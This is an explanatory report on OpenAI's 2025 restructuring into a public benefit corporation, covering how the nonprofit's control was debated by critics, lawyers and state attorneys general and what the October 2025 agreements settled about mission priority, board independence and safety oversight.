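# OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control, and critics' responses

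## How the nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the plan to end that control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control while the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Critics replied that OpenAI had not said what that control would include, and that it might be much weaker than the nonprofit's existing control.

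OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI, Inc. Its charitable purpose, usually called the mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it.

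Donors funded OpenAI's early research with computing credits and, according to OpenAI (2024), $137 million in cash. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the most capable systems would need far more computing power, and it estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion. It did not expect to raise that much from donations.

### The 2019 structure

To bring in investors, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, at first a limited partnership named OpenAI LP and later a limited liability company (the LLC). According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), the nonprofit controlled the LLC through OpenAI GP LLC, a manager entity it wholly owned. The nonprofit's directors therefore had authority over the business itself, not only over who ran it. Investors and employees held rights to a share of the profits.

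The LLC's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", in a notice that Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, former employees and advocates, later quoted to regulators. The full agreement is not public, but the same notice appears on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers a company in which staff held interests. The notice adds that the company might never make a profit, has no obligation to make one, and may put all its cash flow into research without owing its members anything.

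The clause changed the managers' fiduciary duty, their legal obligation to act for a particular purpose or for particular people. Managers of the LLC owed that duty to the mission first. An investor who lost money because the board delayed a product on safety grounds would have had little basis for complaint, because the investor had agreed to those terms.

Investors also accepted a limit on their gains. OpenAI (2019) capped first-round returns at 100 times the money invested and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI designed the cap for the possibility that it would build AGI, which it expected would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

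Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main investor, gave Microsoft no rights to them. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI had considered becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a more familiar structure. When asked in 2019 why it had not done so, co-founder Greg Brockman said OpenAI needed custom rules: a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

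The board used its power in November 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to resign en masse, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and directors who had reportedly voted to fire him were leaving. Investors took the episode as a warning that the nonprofit's authority was real, and reportedly began pressing OpenAI to end it. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer-advocacy group, thought the nonprofit had lost, and asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now controlled the charity that was supposed to govern it. Both readings are plausible, because the board had the legal power to remove a chief executive but could not keep him out over the opposition of the company's employees and funders.

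### What the law requires of a charity and of a PBC

State attorneys general can sue a charity's directors on the public's behalf if they stray from its mission, since a charity has no shareholders to do so. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

Delaware has authority because OpenAI incorporated the nonprofit there. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its purpose and protect its assets. An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose exceeds the corporation's legal powers, and the attorney general is responsible for protecting the beneficiaries. California has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets there. The state's Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting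 their assets (section 12598) and lets the attorney general go to court to secure compliance (section 12591).

These powers apply only to the charity, and they reached OpenAI's commercial business only because the nonprofit managed it. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) make this point central to their case in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*. Michael Dorff teaches law at UCLA and has written a book on PBCs, and Tyler Whitmer runs a legal nonprofit and helped organize Not for Private Gain. They warned that if the nonprofit lost control of the business, the attorneys general could still give the nonprofit orders, but it might have no power to carry them out.

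A PBC is a for-profit corporation. Section 365 of the Delaware Code (2024) requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation, the corporation's founding document. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, by contrast, may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that PBC directors need not pursue the highest price for stockholders to the exclusion of the public benefit, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

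Permission to balance the mission against profit is much weaker than a duty to put the mission first. Suppose a new model would earn billions of dollars but its safety tests are worrying. The LLC's operating agreement required the mission to prevail, but a PBC's directors may weigh the facts and either hold the model back or release it. Dorff and Whitmer wrote that Delaware law allows directors to choose profit over purpose even when a nonprofit has appointed them.

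Enforcement is weaker as well. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and as of May 2025, according to Not for Private Gain, there was no known reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created the form in 2013. But a company's certificate of incorporation can change these default rules, and much of the later argument over OpenAI concerned what its certificate would contain.

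### The December 2024 plan

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to convert the LLC into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would no longer govern the company. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history.

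OpenAI said it needed the change to raise capital, because rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and investors willing to back it on that scale wanted conventional equity. It added that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider" the interests of those who financed the mission. Not for Private Gain argued that the board could already consider investors' interests wherever that served the mission, but could not favor them at the mission's expense. On that view, OpenAI was describing the central protection of the 2019 structure as a defect.

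Investors had made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring by set deadlines. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt without a restructuring, according to Fortune (2026). Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, gave the deadline as October 2026 and the interest rate as ten percent. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would shrink by up to $20 billion, to $10 billion, if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026.

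SoftBank's published condition required a recapitalization of OpenAI's "economic waterfall", the order in which a company pays out its profits, but did not mention ending the nonprofit's control. Not for Private Gain argued that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps, but not why removing the caps meant ending the nonprofit's control.

### The campaign against the plan

The plan had two sets of opponents. One was a coalition of California nonprofits, later known as EyesOnOpenAI. In January 2025 it urged the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate, and in April it filed a formal petition backed by around 50 organizations. The coalition mainly wanted an independent valuation of the charity's assets, so that the nonprofit would receive full value for what it gave up. It also wanted assurance that the nonprofit would be truly independent of the company afterwards.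 OpenAI had appointed a commission to advise on its future philanthropy, which Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, called "a calculated PR stunt".

In Not for Private Gain (2025), a letter dated April 17 and made public on April 23, more than 30 people asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to stop the restructuring no matter how much the nonprofit was paid. Whitmer wrote most of it with Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz (all three Nobel laureates), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, several professors of corporate law and nine former OpenAI employees besides Hedley.

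The letter identified six safeguards in the existing structure and judged what would become of each under the December plan:

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit motives are subordinate to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, enforceable by the attorneys general | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits are capped, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no |
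| The board has an independent majority | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity | Yes | No by default |
| The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival stands | Yes | Unknown |

Some of these judgments have stronger evidence than others. Under Delaware's default rules for PBCs, the mission would lose its priority and the duty to it would no longer be enforceable. The entry on profit caps relied on press reports, and "unknown" meant only that OpenAI had not commented. The "yes" for an independent board was generous. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in the company, but Obsolete found that at least seven of the ten, or their spouses, had significant investments in firms that did business with OpenAI.

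The group argued against any sale of control because the nonprofit's mission was to make AGI go well, and no endowment could buy a position comparable to controlling one of the leading AI companies. The letter compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Obsolete, which was broadly sympathetic to the letter, raised an alternative that OpenAI had not proposed. It suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion, devoted to lobbying for binding safeguards on every developer, might serve the mission better than one controlling a single company that others could overtake.

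OpenAI's better argument was that it had to stay competitive. A nonprofit that falls behind has little influence over how AGI arrives, and the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective. The letter answered that the structure accepted competitive disadvantages on purpose, and that racing ahead helped the mission only if humanity was better off with OpenAI in front. It then listed reasons to doubt that humanity would be, including reports of shortened safety testing and an unkept promise to give 20 percent of computing power to a safety team. The list is awkward for the letter's position, since everything on it happened under nonprofit control. The letter conceded in a footnote that a reader might take this as evidence that the structure did not work, but argued that an enforceable commitment should be enforced rather than removed.

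For that reason, the letter asked for more than a halt. It listed 13 questions for the attorneys general to pursue, such as who would own AGI and who would have recourse if the PBC acted against humanity's interests. It also asked them to make sure the board had a disinterested majority, relevant expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt information from management. It asked them to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

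An OpenAI spokesperson said that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that the new company would resemble the public benefit corporations of its competitors Anthropic and xAI, except that those did not support a nonprofit (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). This did not answer the objection, which was about control rather than funding.

Both attorneys general were already looking into the plan when the letter arrived, and a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk added to the pressure. California requires notice of such a transaction but sets no deadline for the attorney general's decision, Rose Chan Loui, who directs a UCLA center on nonprofits, told Obsolete. But OpenAI faced a year-end deadline from its investors, and Dorff thought the only way to meet it was "to settle with everybody".

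## The announcement of May 5, 2025 and the dispute over what control meant

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI published a statement by Bret Taylor, chair of the nonprofit's board, together with a letter from Altman to employees. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI and would continue to do so. The LLC would become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder in it.

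Altman said investors and employees would hold ordinary stock instead of rights to capped profits. He thought the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that many companies were competing. Independent financial advisers would help set the size of the nonprofit's shareholding, which Taylor declined to give when reporters asked. Taylor did tell them that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the same people as the nonprofit's directors at first (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

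Altman's stated reasons for the new company form were mostly financial. He wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use AI already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. A more familiar structure would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies. The nonprofit's shares would also gain value as the PBC grew, and would fund work in areas such as health and education.

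Taylor and Altman both said the board decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They thanked the two offices but did not say what either had asked for. Their account is consistent with the view that regulators would not have accepted the December plan, but it does not prove it.

### What changed from the December plan

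SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the revised plan kept all the steps of the December 2024 plan with "one key difference", which was that the nonprofit would control the new PBC. OpenAI also confirmed press reports that it would abolish the profit caps.

The nonprofit was therefore better off than it would have been under the December plan, but compared with the 2019 structure, it stood to lose the profits above the caps and its position as manager of the business. Much of the argument depended on which comparison people made. Taylor called the new plan and the existing structure "extremely close", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. OpenAI's critics made the same comparison and disagreed.

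### First reactions

Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA specialist in nonprofit law, saw potential in the plan but wanted to know what would back up the word "control", according to 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, a podcast interview recorded the day after the announcement. In Lynette Bye's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?*, Chan Loui described what control might require. Besides a majority of the votes, the nonprofit could have contractual rights to veto decisions or to govern future AGI technology. Contracts could also stop investors from suing if OpenAI did not maximize their profits.

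Members of Not for Private Gain were less pleased. Page Hedley, who had helped write the April letter, said the announcement did "not seem at all like a victory". CTech reported that Hedley asked whether OpenAI's commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to its mission and who would own the technology. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Bye that the nonprofit would not have control in any meaningful sense if it only appointed directors and the PBC ran things.

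Public Citizen objected for a different reason. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, took the announcement as a promise to keep the status quo with marginal changes. He argued that the status quo had already failed, because OpenAI had led the industry in rushing out risky technology since November 2023 while under nonprofit control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) argued that a future board could in theory fire Altman again, but that almost all of the board's members had changed since 2023 and Altman now had a much tighter hold on it. If that is right, better legal powers for the nonprofit would help only if its directors were willing to use them.

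Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the announcement "changes nothing". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal 'Changes Nothing'* (2025) reported his complaint that charitable assets would still go to private persons, including Altman, OpenAI's investors and Microsoft. Musk objected to who received the charity's wealth, which continued nonprofit control did not address. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and an attempt to slow it down. OpenAI later won the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

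Investors seemed content with the new structure. Altman acknowledged that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but he thought the structure was good enough and said he was "happy not to have" money from investors who did not care about the mission. On May 13, Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, told an earnings press conference that "nothing has really changed". NBC DFW reported that Goto also said SoftBank had expected something like this and did not think it was the wrong direction. SoftBank still wanted the restructuring finished by the end of the year.

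Critics quoted Goto's remark as a sign that the concession was hollow, but it also has a more innocent reading. SoftBank's published condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, and the revised plan still replaced the capped profit shares with stock. So SoftBank may never have needed the nonprofit to give up control. Microsoft, which reportedly could block the restructuring, had not agreed to it and was still negotiating.

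Attorney General Bonta's office said its review was continuing. Attorney General Jennings intended to check that the plan served OpenAI's charitable purpose and that the nonprofit kept "appropriate control" of the business.

Nobody outside the negotiations knew what that control would include. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, asked whether the nonprofit would have any say in daily operations, and whether new investors could dilute its stake until it lost control. Special voting shares would prevent this, and the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering them as a defense against a takeover by Musk. Wired reported that the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire them.

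### The argument that voting control is not enough

In mid-May, Not for Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general again. The five signatories included Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and Michael Dorff. Because OpenAI had released so few details, they assessed what Delaware law would provide by default. They assumed in OpenAI's favor that the nonprofit would control the vote for the PBC's board.

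The group updated its list of six safeguards as follows:

| Safeguard in the 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit is subordinate to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, enforceable by the attorneys general | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped | Rumored no | No |
| The board has an independent majority | Unknown | Unknown |
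| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival stands | Unknown | Unknown |

The letter focused on the top two rows, which together determine whether anyone can make OpenAI put its mission first. Under the 2019 structure, the attorneys general could do this because they supervised the nonprofit that managed the LLC. The group argued that converting to a PBC would weaken this arrangement in three ways.

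The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, no matter who elects them. Although the nonprofit had chosen the directors, it could not order them to follow its own, stricter duty.

The group gave an example. Suppose the PBC's directors put profit first in some decision, such as releasing a lucrative model despite worrying safety tests, and the nonprofit fires them. Their replacements face the same facts and owe the same duty to balance, so they might have to make the same choice, even though the nonprofit could fire them for it too. If they put the mission first regardless, investors might sue them.

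The example probably overstates how tightly the law would bind the replacement directors. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer explained that Delaware courts defer heavily to boards, including those of PBCs, so shareholders would find it hard to sue directors for neglecting the public benefit. But the same deference should help directors who hold a model back after weighing the interests involved. The nonprofit could therefore often change the decision by changing the directors. By default, though, it could not legally oblige them to put the mission first, so the result would depend on whom it appointed and how they used their discretion.

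Shareholders do not run a corporation, even when they hold most of the votes. They elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions that the directors propose. The letter quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), which describes shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect".

Whitmer compared the LLC's manager to someone with a hand on a lever. After the conversion, the nonprofit would only decide whose hand was on it. The nonprofit could stop the LLC from releasing an unsafe model, but with a PBC it would have to rely on the directors it had elected, or replace them in time. The right to fire the chief executive, which the nonprofit's board used in November 2023, would by default belong to the PBC's board.

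Taylor's remark that the same people would probably sit on both boards weakens this objection somewhat, because directors who learned of a dangerous release in one role could act on it in the other. But they would still owe different duties in each role, and Taylor had said only that the overlap was likely at the start.

A weaker nonprofit would also weaken state attorneys general, who would have no direct authority over a PBC board's choice to favor profit unless it involved a crime. Enforcement would fall to shareholders, who would have no reported case to cite as precedent.

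The nonprofit would be a shareholder and could bring such a case itself. Whitmer thought this was a poor substitute, because a lawsuit starts after the harm and can take years. That is a serious drawback if the harm comes from releasing a dangerous AI system, because no court can undo the release.

### The remedies the group proposed

Because the argument was about defaults, OpenAI could answer much of it by changing them. *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to insist on a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation making the mission and the Charter the primary duty of its directors and officers, ahead of shareholders' interests. The clause was to be at least as strong as the LLC's operating agreement.

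The group also proposed two ways to make that duty enforceable. OpenAI could give the nonprofit at least the powers it held over the LLC, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, and protect those powers from amendment or dilution. Alternatively, the certificate could create a different enforcement system, as independent and robust as supervision by the attorneys general. Whitmer imagined an outside body with no financial ties to OpenAI and enough money to take on one of the world's largest companies, but thought preserving the attorneys general's existing role would be simpler.

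It is uncertain how far the certificate could change the directors' duties. Delaware allows a corporation to include almost any provision about its directors' powers that does not conflict with state law, but state law defines a PBC by its directors' duty to balance competing interests. Whitmer acknowledged that some balancing would have to remain, and suggested wording that put a "really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially in decisions about the safety of advanced models. Courts had decided few cases on the question, and shareholders could challenge whatever OpenAI wrote. An LLC suited the purpose better because its members can rewrite its managers' duties almost freely.

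One advantage of a certificate over the operating agreement would be that the public could read it. Whitmer also hoped that OpenAI would include the Charter's promise to assist a rival in the certificate, so that future investors could not claim they had never agreed to it.

The group set aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, but warned that giving them up could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. It was otherwise hopeful, concluding that the May 5 announcement suggested the nonprofit's board was listening, and that OpenAI could simplify its finances without giving its mission lower priority.

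### OpenAI's reply to California's attorney general

On May 15, two of OpenAI's outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, sent Bonta a 13-page letter, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were answering the petition that the California coalition had filed in April, but they dealt with many of the same questions as *Not for Private Gain*.

The lawyers said the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale or other change of control. This settled the question that Bloomberg had left open. The powers went beyond a shareholder's default rights and partly met the group's request for stronger ones. The sole right to appoint directors would not shrink as new investors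 bought shares, but the lawyers did not say whether OpenAI could later amend that right.

They also wrote that a nonprofit board with an independent majority would remain in control after the restructuring. This addressed an item that Not for Private Gain had marked "unknown". They listed the board's experienced members and the changes it had made since November 2023, such as a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained the letter for the newsletter Obsolete. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), Lovely quoted a former employee who dismissed this account and said that Altman's loyalists held a supermajority on the board.

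The lawyers conceded the critics' premise that the PBC's directors must balance the mission, the interests of people the company affects and the interests of shareholders. But they wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as" the LLC did. They presented the balancing requirement as an advantage because it would make the PBC accountable to investors while the nonprofit kept it faithful to the mission. They did not offer a clause in the certificate that would put the mission first.

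The lawyers defended the restructuring by pointing to competition for capital. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had attached conditions. Lovely found this hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed, although both can be true if some investors declined and others offered more than OpenAI needed.

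The lawyers' letter attributed the refusals to the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". That is a reason to issue ordinary stock, but it does not explain why directors should stop putting the mission first. Not for Private Gain had already pointed out the same gap in the December plan.

The lawyers said less about technology. According to them, the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests in the LLC for a substantial stake in the PBC and would "enjoy access" to the PBC's intellectual property, staff and funds. Lovely inferred that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would have something like a license to use it. The wording supports that inference but does not confirm it. The lawyers did not repeat Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

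The lawyers also rejected the coalition's demand for an independent valuation of what the nonprofit should receive for giving up control, on the grounds that it was no longer doing so. They criticized the petition for claiming that OpenAI meant to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. As Lovely noted, that had been OpenAI's publicly understood plan when the coalition filed its petition in April.

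The lawyers also questioned the source of the criticism, writing that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall" and mentioning Musk nearly 20 times. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained that OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members to propose a partnership while implying that the coalition worked with Musk. Not for Private Gain told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor. Bonta could not have judged the critics' reading of Delaware law by whether some of them shared Musk's interests.

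Whitmer welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC" that the nonprofit still had. The lawyers' list of powers did not include firing the PBC's executives or stopping the release of a model. The lawyers also did not say whether the Charter's promise to assist a rival would bind the new company, or how the attorneys general could act if its directors chose profit over the mission.

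## The seven questions of August 2025 and the answers of October 2025

Three months after the May announcement, OpenAI still had not publicly explained what nonprofit control would include. On August 4, 2025, its critics asked the company seven questions in an open letter. Not For Private Gain's lead authors organized the letter with the California coalition EyesOnOpenAI and The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies. They addressed it to OpenAI, unlike the April and May letters, which had gone to the attorneys general.

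Encode (2025) counted more than 100 signatories, including over 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart, Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the actor Stephen Fry and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had worked to oust Altman in November 2023. The signatories called themselves the "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission", since that mission is to benefit all of humanity. Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, quoted their complaint that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". The nonprofit was giving up rights in the company in exchange for shares, and Altman both ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board.

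On September 11, Taylor (2025) gave some further details in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, without mentioning the letter. He wrote that the nonprofit's stake in the PBC would exceed $100 billion and that the PBC's governing documents would require the mission to guide safety decisions. The next day, Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject the plan "categorically".

### The October agreements

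OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Both attorneys general had agreed not to object, on nearly identical conditions. California's are in a memorandum of understanding between the nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had begun her review a year earlier and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed her three aims: to keep the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to technology.

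The California memorandum is a contract that ends only if both sides agree in writing, and San Francisco's Superior Court hears any dispute about it. So if OpenAI breaks a specific promise in the memorandum, the state can sue over that promise without having to show a general breach of charity law.

Most of what the public knows about the seven questions comes from these agreements and from the PBC's certificate of incorporation:

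| Question | Position after the restructuring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the mission have legal priority over profit? | Yes on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two | Partly answered |
| 2. Does the nonprofit keep management control? | It appoints the PBC's directors and can halt releases, but no longer manages the business | Partly answered |
| 3. Do the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts? | New independence rules, which the PBC's board applies to itself | Partly answered |
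| 4. Do the profit caps remain? | No; the nonprofit has shares and a warrant instead | Answered |
| 5. Will OpenAI commercialize AGI? | It can, and Microsoft's rights now include AGI | Answered |
| 6. Does the Charter still apply? | The PBC must publish it, but it is not in the certificate | Partly answered |
| 7. Will OpenAI publish the operating agreement? | It has not done so | Unanswered |

### Priority of the mission over profit

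In May, Not For Private Gain had asked for a clause in the certificate putting the mission first. The attorneys general obtained one limited to safety and security issues. On those issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, they follow the usual rule for PBCs and balance the mission against profit.

In the earlier example of a lucrative new model with worrying safety tests, the certificate does not let directors count the expected revenue as a reason to release the model. For these decisions, the clause is stricter than the "really heavy thumb on the scale" that Whitmer had suggested, because directors may not weigh anything against safety.

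How much this protects depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". The memorandum includes everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, but OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements in September 2026. Lobbying is a hard case because a company might oppose a safety law for financial reasons. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expressed regret that the clause did not explicitly cover such decisions. The LLC's operating agreement had put the mission ahead of profit without limiting this to particular subjects.

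### The nonprofit's control of the PBC

As OpenAI's lawyers had promised in May, the nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, through its Class N common stock. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote in elections of directors. New investors therefore cannot gain control simply by buying enough ordinary stock, which was one of the worries in May.

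According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate, both the nonprofit and a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can remove directors, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than one third of the board in any 12 months. The board had seven members at the time of the restructuring, so the limit was two a year.

Such a vote would be hard to win because the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it, so Microsoft could block it with its stake of about 27 percent. Not For Private Gain nevertheless thought the shareholders' power to remove directors weakened the nonprofit, because they could use it against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. The nonprofit's percentage may also fall as the PBC issues more stock.

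The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, gives the nonprofit a more direct power. It oversees the whole enterprise's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model falls within the risk thresholds for release in OpenAI's own rules. The agreements also require a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

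This partly answers Whitmer's objection that the nonprofit would no longer directly control the company. If the committee learns of a dangerous release in time, it can stop the release without first replacing the PBC's directors. To help it learn in time, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and board committees and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he owes no duty to the PBC's shareholders.

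The exact extent of the committee's power is harder to establish. The memorandum defines it partly by reference to "current practice" before the restructuring and to a resolution the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. Neither that resolution nor the approval contract was public in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

On matters other than safety and security, the nonprofit lost the authority it had as manager of the LLC. If it objects to how the PBC prices its products or whom it hires as chief executive, it can replace the PBC's directors, but the agreements don't let it make those decisions itself.

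The nonprofit's control also lasts only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The attorney general can use that time to investigate, with experts paid for by the nonprofit, but would need some other legal ground to stop the change.

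The attorneys general kept authority over how the nonprofit uses its powers. In principle, they could act if the nonprofit's board kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Their authority covers less of the business than before, but they may use it more. The memorandum makes senior PBC staff available to California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee available twice a year.

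### Directors' financial conflicts

The signatories had asked about financial conflicts among the nonprofit's directors. The agreements mainly regulate the PBC's board, although the two boards have almost all the same members. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations.

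The PBC's board decides whether a relationship could compromise someone's judgment. Not For Private Gain expressed concern that the board would apply this test too generously, since OpenAI already called some directors independent despite their ties to OpenAI through other companies. The California memorandum does not require directors to publish their investments. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said Altman was reportedly not taking equity in the new company, but that settles the question of equity for only one director.

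A director can also have a conflict without owning shares. Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also joined the PBC's board, where they must give weight to shareholders' interests except on safety and security. OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure* as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business well can supervise it better. But when the nonprofit's directors decide whether to remove someone from the PBC's board, they are mostly judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire is effectively meaningless and mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

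The agreements address this in two ways. Within a year of the restructuring, one more of the nonprofit's existing directors must serve only on its board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company officer helps teach directors when to put the company's interests aside. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked what further safeguards would protect the nonprofit's independence.

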